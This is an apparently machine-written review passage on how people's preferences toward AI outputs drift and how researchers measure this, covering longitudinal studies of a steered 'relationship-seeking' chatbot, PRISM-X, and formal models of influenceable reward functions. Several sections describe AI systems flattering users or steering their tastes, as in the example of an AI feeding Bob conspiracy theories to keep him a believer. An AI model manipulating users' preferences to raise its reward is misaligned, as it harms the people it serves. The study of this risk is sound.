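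Weak or conflicted preferences seem to be less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, and were less consistent when their original preference was slight. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports that when researchers repeatedly asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, they changed their answers about 10–18% of the time in controversial cases. They changed their answers more often when they found the decision difficult, though they may have found it difficult because they cared a great deal about both patients.

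Evidence also suggests that PRISM's ratings captured lasting preferences. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on the ratings and invited 530 of the original participants back two years later. In blind conversations, participants preferred these models to a generic version, which would be surprising if the ratings had been mostly noise.

But training a model on a participant's own ratings worked only slightly better than training it on everyone's, so the ratings may reflect what people generally like more than one person's taste. The trained models also wrote longer answers and flattered users more, so they may have learned preferences that people would not endorse on reflection.

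### What people say and what they reward

If ratings express preferences, they should bear some relation to what people say they want. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested this with 29,347 PRISM ratings by 1,396 people. Before talking to any model, participants had rated how important it was to them that an AI's responses were factual, creative, safe and so on. The researchers checked whether people who considered a quality more important also rewarded it more when they rated responses.

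Whether people's stated priorities matched their ratings depended on how the researchers measured each quality. They first used simple features of the text, such as the number of numerals and capitalised words for factual content. On these measures, stated priorities had almost no relation to ratings. They then used other participants' opinions of each model. People who said creativity was relatively important to them tended to give higher ratings to models that others found creative, and the same pattern held on average across the seven qualities.

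A gap between stated and revealed preferences can therefore come from how the researcher measures them. If the organiser asks for an "inviting" poster, her choices may look unrelated to her request when a researcher measures brightness, but consistent with it when other people judge how inviting each poster is. But the better match in PRISM might have other causes. Averaging many people's opinions is more reliable than counting words, and models that seemed good in one respect usually seemed good in others.

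People also gave higher ratings to longer responses, although the survey had left out length. Length was more strongly associated with ratings than any of the text features chosen to match the survey. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight, but people's general priorities did not predict how much they rewarded it.

Even so, information about individual participants hardly helped predict their ratings. A model based on everyone's data ordered 65.8% of response pairs correctly, and adding the most useful personal information raised this by only 0.13 percentage points. The median participant had six conversations, which may be too few to learn someone's taste.

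Choices can sometimes convey a preference better than a description does. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 people made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. They then wrote a prompt explaining their preferences to an AI agent that would choose for them. They could look back at their choices as they wrote. They then made 13 new choices, which the researchers used to test the agent's predictions.

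| Information given to the agent | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The person's prompt | 71% |
| A description written by an AI from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices were enough to match the prompt if they came from the harder questions. Two easy ones gave only 68%, because nearly everyone answers those the same way. The AI-written descriptions did about as well as the choices themselves, so these preferences could be put into words, but most people left out useful details. Their prompts averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI's.

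People's choices predicted only slightly better than the prompt, and for 28% of participants the prompt predicted better. People were also poor at judging which method would work better for them. When one method was better, only 56% picked it, a rate that could be due to chance.

The test may have favoured choices, because the agent had to predict more choices of the same kind and the form of a question can affect the answer, as it does in preference reversals. Two choices between posters would probably reveal less than two choices between lotteries, because posters can differ in hundreds of ways and lotteries differ in only a few. However, a visual style may be harder to put into words than an attitude to risk.

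### Measurement practices

The most basic safeguard is to record the brief before the user sees any output, because people's later accounts of what they first wanted are unreliable. The brief should separate firm requirements from passing ideas and include examples the user likes, since people leave a lot out of written descriptions.

Criteria drift means that no brief will be complete. Researchers can ask users to date each later change and say whether it fills a gap or reverses an earlier requirement. If the organiser had never thought about lettering, a new wish for hand-drawn letters fills a gap, while a switch from photographs to illustrations reverses a requirement.

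At the end, users should rate early and late drafts again, blind and in random order. Blind rating is harder here than it was with DeepDrummer, because people recognise posters they have spent an hour on. Researchers could instead use images the user hasn't seen, some generated from the first prompt and others from the last. Users can compare images side by side, but this works less well for sound. When Alain and colleagues asked people to choose between two drum loops, listeners tended to forget the first by the end of the second.

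Having someone rate a few unrelated posters at both the start and the end would help reveal a change in how they use the scale. If the ratings all rise by about a point, the person has probably become more generous. The posters need to vary in style, because a rise for the illustrations alone could be a change in taste. Chen and colleagues used a similar correction in their Chatbot Arena study. They estimated the drift in people's standards from votes on other unchanged models, and subtracting it reduced the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points to 0.19.

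Researchers should also ask for ratings again after a delay, because some effects of choosing fade within minutes or days. But people often change their answers when nothing important has happened, so a different rating three days later doesn't prove that an effect has worn off. Researchers can account for this by asking people to re-rate their own posters alongside other people's posters that they liked just as much at the end of the session. If ratings of their own posters fall further, some of the original satisfaction probably came from having just made them.

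## Studies that follow users over weeks and years

Most of the experiments described so far lasted an hour or less, so they can't show whether people tire of what they liked at first or whether a new preference lasts beyond the session. A few studies have followed people for weeks or years. The largest month-long trial concerns AI companionship, so its results apply only indirectly to writing and design.

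### A month with a relationship-seeking AI

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an AI behaves like a friend by joking, expressing simulated emotion, claiming experiences of its own and showing a personal interest in the user. They recruited 2,028 British adults, representative of the population in age, gender and race, to talk to a version of Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation.

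The researchers controlled how friendly the model was with a steering vector. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers used pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one distant, to train another list of numbers that could push the activations towards either kind of reply. If h stands for the activations partway through the model and v for the steering vector, the model continues its calculation from

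h + λv

A positive dose (λ) makes the model warmer, a negative one makes it colder, and zero leaves it unchanged. Each participant talked to a model with one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) for the whole month. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the model seemed more relationship-seeking at higher doses while its replies stayed coherent. In simulated conversations, asking the steered model to change its manner had little effect, so participants could not easily undo their dose.

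The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their personal lives or UK policy, and to use a model with or without a memory of earlier conversations. After every conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likeable, engaging and helpful the AI was. On Fridays they also rated their attachment to it, including how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over.

In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions (those with a positive dose) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. So slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people growing to like the cold versions, and the rest from people tiring of the warm ones. Warm and cold versions seemed equally helpful throughout.

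People found the model most engaging at a 0.5 dose of warmth, and the full dose put some of them off. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the median model from 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their own model at a dose of 0.28.

The lead may also have shrunk because people with a warm AI came to see warmth as normal and rated each conversation against that, since each participant experienced only one level of warmth. Random assignment rules out a general change in how people used the rating scale, which would have affected both groups, but it doesn't rule out this explanation. Neither do the steady helpfulness ratings, because there was no gap in helpfulness to shrink. Having both groups rate the same unfamiliar conversations at the end would have been a better test.

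### Liking the system and wanting more of it

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it, and one can change without the other. Although the warm versions became less engaging, people who used them felt about 6 points sadder at the end of each week than people with cold versions. This sadness grew over the month in every group, and faster at higher doses. People also felt less and less understood by the AI. At the end, the warm group rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, but their emotional and social health was no better than the cold group's.

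Kirk and colleagues also looked at each person's trends and found that for 23% of participants, sadness at parting rose while liking fell. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. But they classified people by the direction of each trend, so the 23% may include some whose feelings barely changed.

The evidence that participants wanted to keep using the AI is weaker than the evidence that its appeal faded. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, and someone can be sorry that a routine is ending without wanting more of it. Participants were paid, so their continued use is weak evidence that they wanted the AI. The study also tested whether people would give up unpaid time for it. At the end, they could finish immediately or stay to say goodbye to the AI, and 44%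 said goodbye. On average, this rate did not differ between warm and cold versions, partly because many people with the coldest version also said goodbye.

It is also unclear how long the greater interest in companionship lasts. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session with the AI, and its warmth had no effect on their intentions a month later. However, the daily group answered on their last day of conversations. The results could differ because the daily group had more conversations, or because the single-session group had a month to forget theirs.

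### Why short-term ratings can mislead developers

Developers usually train models on ratings from single conversations, where warmth is most appealing. Kirk and colleagues therefore conclude that these ratings systematically overestimate how much people will approve of a relationship-seeking AI in the long term. Their data support the claim that the ratings overstate how strongly people prefer warm versions, but people still preferred those versions after four weeks.

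The size of the preference for warmth matters when warmth competes with another quality. Suppose a colder model gives clearer answers, and users value this at a steady 6 points. It would lose to the warm model by 5 points in the first conversation but win by 2 in the twentieth. A developer who collected only first impressions would train the warm model, even though users would prefer the colder one after a month.

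### Whether old ratings predict new preferences

*PRISM-X*, a separate project with the same lead author, covers a much longer period. Its 530 participants returned about 22 months after first rating models for PRISM. Kirk and colleagues compared the two models trained on those ratings with a generic small version of Llama, and with a model given a written description of the person but no extra training.

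| Model | Chosen as best after one reply | Rating after a conversation, compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the person's own old ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Trained on everyone's old ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Generic | 22.0% | n/a |
| Given a written description | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

The old ratings were still useful, but adapting to a person's own ratings added only about 1.5 points out of 100. The gain could be small because people mostly want the same things, because individual tastes changed in two years, or because the training method learned too little from each person's ratings. A fifth model trained on ratings from the previous week would help distinguish these explanations. If it did no better than the model trained on the person's old ratings, changing tastes would probably not be the reason.

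No method could have predicted people's choices perfectly, because their answers varied even within a session. They ranked their top-rated model first only 69% of the time.

Participants' stated preferences seemed steadier. In 2023 they had written a short statement about how an AI should behave. When they saw it again, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences, even though the share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%.

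The researchers then invited people to edit their statements to reflect their current preferences, and 248 people (47%) made changes. At least 206 of them had earlier agreed that the old statement still fitted, since only 42 people had not. Some edits only corrected the wording, while others added exceptions to a rule or dropped it. Asking people whether an old statement still fits can therefore miss changes they would make if they could edit it.

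Even the edits are an uncertain measure of what changed over two years. People made them after talking to four models for most of an hour, so some may reflect that session, but seeing their old words may also have discouraged people from writing something different. Asking people for a new statement before showing them the old one would have been a stricter test. A general statement can also stay the same while a person's specific preferences change a lot. The jazz evening organiser could want "honest, friendly" help in both years and still have lost interest in muted photographs.

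### Reading a description of one's own tastes

People may also change their preferences when they see how a system describes them. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Authoring the Self*, tested an editable taste profile on MovieLens, a website that recommends films. A language model summarised each user's recent favourites, long-term likes and long-term dislikes. Users could rewrite any of this text, and the model used their edits when updating the summary after new ratings. The edits did not affect which films the site recommended.

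Over eight weeks, 216 of the 1,775 eligible users edited their profiles. They rewrote or replaced over half of the summaries of their dislikes but kept more of the sentences about films they had enjoyed over the years. Editing peaked in the second week, then declined. Sun and colleagues think it declined because the profiles were coming to match how users saw themselves, but users may have lost interest in a new feature.

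Users who edited their profiles at least twice re-rated about 2.5 times as many films as those who never did. They also rated more films overall, but only about 1.5 times as many. Reading the profile may have led them to reconsider their tastes, or they may have noticed that old ratings were misleading the system and corrected them. One user, for example, had rated films after watching them with other people, and those ratings did not reflect the user's own taste.

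The study doesn't show whether the profile caused the extra re-rating, because every eligible user had access to it. The researchers adjusted for how active people had been in the previous eight weeks, but people who choose to edit a profile may already be inclined to revise their ratings.

The researchers also compared how four people described their tastes before and after the trial. The later descriptions were generally more specific. One person first said they went through phases of watching different genres, then later described how their choices depended on mood and how they sometimes explored a foreign director's work. This sounds more like learning to describe a taste than acquiring a new one. With only four people and no comparison group, this is weak evidence that seeing a profile helps people describe their tastes.

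Researchers could test whether a profile changes tastes by delaying access to it for a random half of users and comparing the two groups' ratings of films they had not seen before. They could also randomly vary which of a person's real interests the profile mentions first. If people then moved towards the interests listed first, the profile would be influencing their tastes as well as describing them.

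### Learning how a message was made

In a four-week study of messages encouraging exercise, people changed which of a set of fixed messages they preferred. Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, asked participants, mostly university students, to describe their situation each day. An app then randomly chose one of five ways to produce a message. Two used fixed texts written by psychologists, picked either at random or by an algorithm that learned from ratings. The other three used a language model to adapt the message to the person. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the language model's messages about 3.8 for helpfulness and the fixed texts about 2.7.

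Nine people took part in interviews afterwards. Each ranked ten messages they had received, two from each method. The interviewer then explained how each method worked and asked them to rank the same messages again.

| Method | Average rank before the explanation | Average rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the person's history | 2.74 | 2.57 |
| Language model alone | 3.49 | 4.12 |
| Language model with a technique chosen by the algorithm | 3.84 | 4.02 |
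| Fixed text chosen at random | 7.11 | 6.72 |
| Fixed text chosen by the algorithm | 7.23 | 6.64 |

A lower number means that people liked the messages more. After the explanation, people liked messages from the language model alone less and the fixed texts somewhat more. One participant trusted the learning system more than "just normal AI" because they believed it had trained on more relevant data, so their preference depended on where they thought the message came from. An organiser who found out that a system had been adding "warm" to her prompts might likewise think less of a poster she had just approved.

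Hofer and colleagues report that nobody went back to their original ranking, and conclude that the new preferences were stable. But both rankings took place in one interview, so the study can't show that the change lasted until the next day. The study also had no group that ranked the messages twice without an explanation, even though people often change their answers when they repeat a task. The average rank was about 4.9, but it would have been 5.5 if everyone had ranked all ten messages without ties, so some rankings were probably incomplete or tied. The largest difference remained after the explanation, with people still ranking all three language-model methods well above the fixed texts.

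When the language model chose the technique, it used the same one, describing the benefits of exercise, for 60–70% of its messages. The algorithm spread its choices more evenly over four techniques. Messages from the two approaches got the same average rating when the language model wrote both. In interviews, though, several participants said they valued discovering techniques they wouldn't have chosen. Daily ratings could easily miss this benefit because each one covers a single message, and people learn from seeing varied messages over a month.

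### What logs of real use can show

Records of ordinary use avoid the artificial conditions of a trial, but few analyses of these records track how people's goals change. Those that do rarely have evidence of what users wanted beyond their prompts.

In *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems*, Xie, Pan and colleagues (2023) found that people make more edits within a session than they do when searching the web, and that their edits look exploratory. *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (2023) explains that this analysis ended a session after a 30-minute gap and did not separate prompts for different scenes, so one session could include several unrelated pictures. Its own analysis of Midjourney logs groups prompts by scene and tracks how the wording changes. It could not use two other public collections because one doesn't record which images users asked to enlarge and the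 other has no user identities or times.

Even a complete record of edits does not show why users made them. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) sorts image-editing requests into types, such as removing something, correcting an error or changing an object's colour. "Make the shirt blue" belongs to the same type whether the user wanted a blue shirt from the start or thought of it only after seeing a red one.

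Researchers can learn more by recording what people intend, as they did in a programming experiment, *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026). In 36% of the control group's conversations, more than half of the prompts fell outside the user's stated intention. Users typically first departed from it in their second prompt, just after seeing the first answer. When they did, they most often asked about the programming language, perhaps because they needed to understand the code they had received. Such questions may still serve the original goal.

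Logs are better at showing how habits develop across sessions. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024. Across the whole service, the share of conversations in which people asked for generated text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users changed much less, and most of the overall trend came from new users with different habits. A company that compared its April and September prompts might therefore mistake a change in who was using the service for a change in its existing users' preferences.

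These results don't show that individuals' creative goals are stable. Hicke and Tomlinson sorted conversations into nine broad purposes, so a switch from photographs to illustrations would count as no change. They also point out that changes in opposite directions by different people could cancel out in their averages.

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, separated what people ask for from how they ask. They studied the opening prompts of about 140,000 sessions in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. Among regular users, the number of different requests and of different phrasings after i sessions closely followed these formulas:

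requests ≈ 0.645i + 0.898

phrasings ≈ 1.004 ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450

After 20 sessions, that works out to about 14 kinds of request, phrased in only three or four ways. People kept finding new uses for the system, but their way of asking settled within about five sessions. An opening prompt may therefore reflect habit as well as what the person wants this time. Zhu and colleagues looked only at opening prompts, so they could not observe changes of mind later in a session.

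Tests with scripted changes of mind measure how well models keep up with those changes, but not how often real users make them. For *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote dialogues in which a user replaces or withdraws requirements. Models' average scores fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the dialogues contained more outdated information.

### Drop-out and changing models

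When people drop out of a long study, those who remain can seem to have changed. Suppose half of a group rates a system 80 and the other half rates it 40, for an average of 60. If half of the unhappy people leave, the average rises to about 67, although nobody has changed their mind. Some of the longer studies are much more exposed to this problem than others.

| Study | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
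| Relationship-seeking AI | 1,996 had a first conversation | 1,820 reached the final session |
| PRISM-X | 1,500 in the original study | 530 returned |
| Film profiles | 1,775 eligible users | 216 edited a profile; 26 of them completed the final survey |
| Health messages | 93 enrolled | 54 took part; 28 completed the final questionnaire; 9 gave interviews |

The relationship-seeking trial has the most reliable results, because few people dropped out and the dropout rate was similar at every dose. The final surveys on films and health messages mostly describe people who were willing to stay in the study.

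Model upgrades also make it hard to tell how much of a change in someone's prompts or ratings is due to the person and how much to the model. In WildChat, users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began experimenting with new phrasings again. The relationship-seeking trial avoided this problem by using the same model all month, but commercial assistants rarely stay the same for a year. Researchers could keep some outputs from the old model and ask users to rate them again after the upgrade.

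### From companionship to creative work

The appeal of a visual style may fade over time, as the appeal of a warm AI did. An illustration that looks striking in the first hour could seem ordinary after a month of similar ones, while people might come to like a plain photograph more. In the trial, however, habituation affected how engaging people found the AI, but not how helpful. People may similarly tire of a concert poster's style but still think it communicates the time and place just as well.

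Creative users also have more control than the trial's participants did. Someone who tires of bright illustrations can ask for something else, whereas the steering vector kept the AI's manner much the same whatever people asked. Habituation could therefore be less of a problem in creative work, because bored users would explore. But users who have settled into a few ways of asking may not think to ask for something different, and a model with a strong house style may keep producing work in that style.

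A companion doesn't produce a finished product, so the trial could not compare a result with an original brief. An organiser who rates her poster after an hour gives something like a first-session rating, but the poster has to hang for a month. None of these studies asked people to judge their own AI-assisted work again a month later.

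## Formal models and simulated users

Few studies have followed people long enough to learn how their tastes change. Some researchers instead assume a rule for the change and work out its consequences, either with equations or by programming simulated users for training an AI system.

### A model in which the system can change the user

In reinforcement learning, developers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions a system can take, a rule for how each action leads to the next state, and a reward function that scores every step and stays the same throughout the task.

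Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each condition the user might be in. They write the user's condition as θ and include in it anything that affects her evaluations, such as her tastes, beliefs and emotions. The rule for what happens next then covers the user as well as the world:

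T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

This is the probability that the world moves to state sₜ₊₁ and the user to condition θₜ₊₁, given the world's current state, the user's current condition and the system's action, aₜ. In the ordinary model, the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) is the one with the highest expected total reward. Here, each version of the user may have a different best policy. If no policy is best according to every version, someone has to decide which versions' rewards count.

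A three-round example shows how much depends on that decision. Suppose an image model must use one of two styles for the jazz evening organiser's whole session. Style A suits her current taste for muted photographs and doesn't change it, so she gives it 5 points each round. Style B uses bright illustrations. She gives it 2 points in the first round, but seeing it changes her taste, and she gives it 9 in each of the next two. By her original taste, it would still earn 2 each round.

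| Taste used to score each round | Serve A | Push B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original taste | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | A |
| Taste held at that moment | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 2 + 9 + 9 = 20 | B |
| Final taste | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 | B |

The best policy changes with the standard, even though the facts are the same in every row. Developers who don't choose a standard still use one implicitly. Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender system trained on clicks comes closest to using the taste of the moment as its standard. RLHF is similar to using the final standard, because people compare answers after reading them. Learning a user's reward function and then optimising it for a long time is similar to using the original standard.

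Which option scores higher also depends on the length of the session. If each round is scored by the organiser's taste at the time, A earns 5H points over H rounds and B earns 2 + 9(H − 1). A wins a single round by 5 to 2, but B is ahead after two, by 11 to 10. Developers could respond by training the system to look only one round ahead. However, if the organiser scores that round afterwards, with her changed taste, B gets 9 instead of 2. Looking only one round ahead can also encourage other bad behaviour. A misleading headline gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a system has to plan further ahead to learn to avoid it.

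Adding scores from two versions of the organiser to get 20 assumes that a point means the same to both. If she has only started marking more generously, her 9 may be worth less than a 9 at the start. B beats A only if each 9 is worth more than 6.5 points on her old scale. Carroll and colleagues point out that philosophers dispute whether scores from different versions of a person can be compared or added.

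### Why the model can't choose the standard

The original standard can trap people, even though it seems safe because it gives no credit for a change of taste. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer who wants to see more. If the AI learns Bob's preferences after he becomes a believer, it will work to keep him one, even if he starts to change his mind.

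The original standard can also lead a system to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet, and will keep encouraging him after he comes to dislike it. Using the preferences Derek would have had without the system doesn't help, because he would still have wanted to be a poet.

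The numbers in a formal model aren't enough to decide which version of a person to follow. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she wants the nudges, even on days when she is tired. Her example has exactly the same states, actions and scores as Bob's, so anyone who sides with the energetic Diana but against the converted Bob must be relying on something besides those numbers.

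The organiser's scores have the same gap, since they don't record how her preference changed. A rise from 2 to 9 could mean that she discovered a taste for illustration or that a stream of bright pictures wore her down.

### A cautious criterion

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either encourages questionable influence in some example or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious is their own, ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"). A policy passes if every version of the user that the system could bring about scores it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one where switching to another policy would not raise one version's score without lowering another's.

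To apply this criterion to the organiser, we need a value for doing nothing. Suppose that without the system she would make a poster by hand, worth 4 points a round by either taste, or 12 in total. If A is worth 5 points a round by her changed taste as well as her original one, it passes with 15 by both. B fails because it is worth only 6 in total by her original taste. The criterion therefore selects A, which seems sensible.

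Now suppose that her changed taste would give A only 1 point a round.

| Policy | Total by original taste | Total by changed taste |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 12 | 12 |
| Serve A | 15 | 3 |
| Push B | 6 | 27 |

A and B each fail the test under one of her tastes, so only doing nothing passes. Her changed taste rules out A, even though she would acquire that taste only if the system pushed B. The more ways a system could change its user, the more possible tastes can rule out a policy. Doing nothing always passes because the test compares it with itself, and in the examples of Bob and Diana it is the only policy that passes.

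It is also unclear what doing nothing means for a program built to make pictures. The alternative could be a blank screen, a hand-drawn poster or a rival product, and each would set a different standard. Carroll and colleagues accept that this baseline is hard to define. They suggest that if doing nothing is the only option that passes, developers should consider whether to build the system at all.

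The analysis also assumes that developers know every reward function a user might come to have, and what would lead from one to another. In practice they would have to estimate both. Carroll and colleagues say the assumption strengthens their conclusion, because choosing a standard remains difficult even with perfect knowledge. The model is also limited because its reward functions score actions and their results, not changes of taste. If the organiser simply doesn't want an AI to talk her out of photographs, the model can represent that wish only indirectly.

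### Limits on how a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran try to represent such wishes directly in Constructive Alignment, their framework for governing changes in preference. They divide a person's preferences into four layers: passing wants, practical goals, long-term commitments bound up with identity, and abstract values. The organiser might fancy a bright picture tonight, need a poster that people can read from across the street, think of herself as someone who runs a serious jazz night, and care about tradition. The person and the world then change together:

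(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

Here x is the state of the world, θ is the layered preferences, b is the person's beliefs about the world, and a is the system's action. The last term, m, is how the system presents things, for example by showing a grid of four images or asking a question first.

Unlike Carroll and colleagues' model, this equation separates beliefs from preferences, and the algorithm's choices from the interface's design. A change of mind about which posters print well therefore need not count as a change of taste. And if people drift towards bright posters because of the grid, retraining the algorithm may not fix this.

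Kanwal and Tran want the system to improve a person's well-being over the whole interaction, within certain limits. One is a limit on inner conflict:

Σ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh

D_coh measures how much the layers disagree at time t in situation s, γ can give later conflict less weight, and ε_coh is the most conflict the designer will allow. One way to measure disagreement is to treat each layer as a set of probabilities over possible choices. If the organiser's passing wants would pick the bright poster 90% of the time and her commitment to a serious jazz night would pick it 20% of the time, the conflict is large. A system could reduce it by helping her resist a whim or by talking her out of the commitment, and the formula treats both as improvements.

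The limit on later regret has a similar weakness:

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

τ stands for everything that happened, and θ_T for the person's preferences at the end. The measure is high if, looking back, she would rather have had some readily available alternative. Pushing style B would pass this test easily. The organiser's final taste gives B 27 points, far more than A, so she regrets nothing. A limit on regret can't by itself stop a system that teaches people to approve of what it did.

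Kanwal and Tran therefore add a limit on influence. They compare the preferences a person would be expected to have when using the system with those expected under some baseline, and cap both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps over time. Tight enough caps would rule out B, but they would also restrict discovery, since a good teacher may change a student's taste a great deal. The framework allows for this by letting the baseline vary, so in education it could be a human tutor.

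Two more conditions are that the system should not make the factual beliefs behind someone's preferences less accurate, and that it should keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want. The first would rule out turning the organiser against photographs by falsely telling her that they print badly.

Kanwal and Tran don't say how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure conflict, regret or the distance between two sets of preferences, or how to estimate errors in belief. They also don't specify the baseline or the size of any limit, and they describe each of these as an open research question. A designer could therefore choose settings that permit or forbid almost any change in the organiser's taste. Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD because it would often recommend inaction. Their own framework can avoid that result, but only after someone has made the judgements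 it leaves open.

### When users' choices train the next model

The formal models so far involve one person and one system. But companies also train new models on outputs that many users liked, so a shift in taste can affect what the next version produces. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies this loop. In each round, a generator produces candidates, users pick the ones they prefer, and developers retrain the generator on those picks. Users' tastes then move towards what the new generator makes.

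When users see K candidates, the chance that they pick candidate k is:

P(pick xₖ) = exp(τ r(xₖ)) / [exp(τ r(x₁)) + … + exp(τ r(x_K))]

Here r is how well an output matches users' current taste and τ is how decisively they choose (it has nothing to do with the τ in the previous model). With two candidates, this is the Boltzmann formula that developers use in RLHF. Taste is a list of weights, w, on features such as brightness, and it drifts by this rule:

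wₜ₊₁ = (1 − β)wₜ + β φ̄ₜ₊₁

φ̄ is the average of those features in the new generator's output, and β is how far taste moves towards it in each round.

If developers train a generator only on the outputs users pick, it can end up producing a single kind of output, and users' tastes can shift to match. Wei and colleagues prove that this can happen with any kind of output whose features are unlike the others', provided it starts with a large enough lead in both the generator's output and users' tastes.

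To see what the drift in taste adds, suppose 90% of a generator's posters are bright and 10% are muted, but users slightly prefer muted ones, giving them a weight of 0.6 and bright ones 0.5. Suppose also that τ is 5 and that users pick from a very large set.

| Bright posters after round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste stays fixed | 90% | 85% | 77% | 67% | 55% | 42% |
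| Taste moves a tenth of the way each round (β = 0.1) | 90% | 85% | 83% | 86% | 92% | 97% |

Muted posters gradually take over, as users wanted, if tastes are fixed, but if tastes drift, users come to prefer bright posters before the muted ones can catch up. Muted posters would still take over if taste moved only a hundredth of the way each round. The drift rate can therefore determine the outcome, and Wei and colleagues chose their rates instead of estimating them from people.

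Developers can prevent a takeover by mixing the picks with a fixed set of outside data, such as real photographs. If the picks make up a small enough share of the training data, the system has only one long-run outcome, wherever it starts. The proof requires the share of picks, η, to satisfy

η(L_p + 2L_w) < 1

L_p and L_w are upper bounds on how much one round can magnify a small difference in the generator or in taste. Both grow very quickly with τ. At τ = 5, the value in the main experiments, their formulas give an η below about one in ten billion, so the guarantee covers only training that uses practically no picks. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that these are worst-case bounds, and they test more realistic mixtures by experiment.

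The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. In each of 20 rounds, the generator made 10,000 images and simulated users picked 5,000 for training. When the users started with a preference for airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. When they started with a preference for cats, cats came to dominate. When real photographs made up 90% of the training data, the categories stayed nearly equal in size, whichever preference the users started with.

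A well-chosen mix of categories reduces the amount of outside data needed. Wei and colleagues aimed to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% or more of the output, and with such a mix they succeeded when outside data made up a third of the total. An equal mix of all ten categories missed the target for all four, even when it made up half the data.

The users in these experiments were simulated, and the drift rule that updated their taste assumes that people come to like whatever they see most. In the month-long companionship trial, people did grow to like the cold versions of the AI, but they tired of the warm ones, which the rule doesn't allow for. If people tire of a style as it becomes common, it might lose its lead before it takes over. Wei and colleagues mention other response rules and groups with different tastes as possible extensions.

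If a generator narrowed in this way, an individual user would face a problem other than poor steerability. The organiser might write an excellent prompt for a muted poster and still not get one, because the model had almost stopped producing muted posters.

### Simulated shoppers who don't yet know what they want

Testing an AI agent on thousands of people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model to play the user. The simulated user usually knows exactly what it wants and can answer any question about it. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that this is unrealistic. Someone buying their first hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth (the depth of the tread), so asking them how deep it should be is no use.

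CoPref models a user who starts with preferences about only a few features and forms others during the conversation. It uses three categories of features from economics. People can state a preference about a search feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They need to see examples to form a preference about an experience feature, and they need an explanation to form one about a credence feature, such as the choice between two similar fabrics. An agent that only asks questions will therefore never learn some of the user's preferences.

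Saracay and colleagues checked these ideas with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. They asked each person about ten features, and the person could answer or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone needed help with at least one feature. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

This shows that people often can't answer at first, but it is weaker evidence that the help revealed a real preference. The researchers counted any written answer as a success, and people often answer questions they have no view on. Asking again a week later, without the examples, would have been a stricter test.

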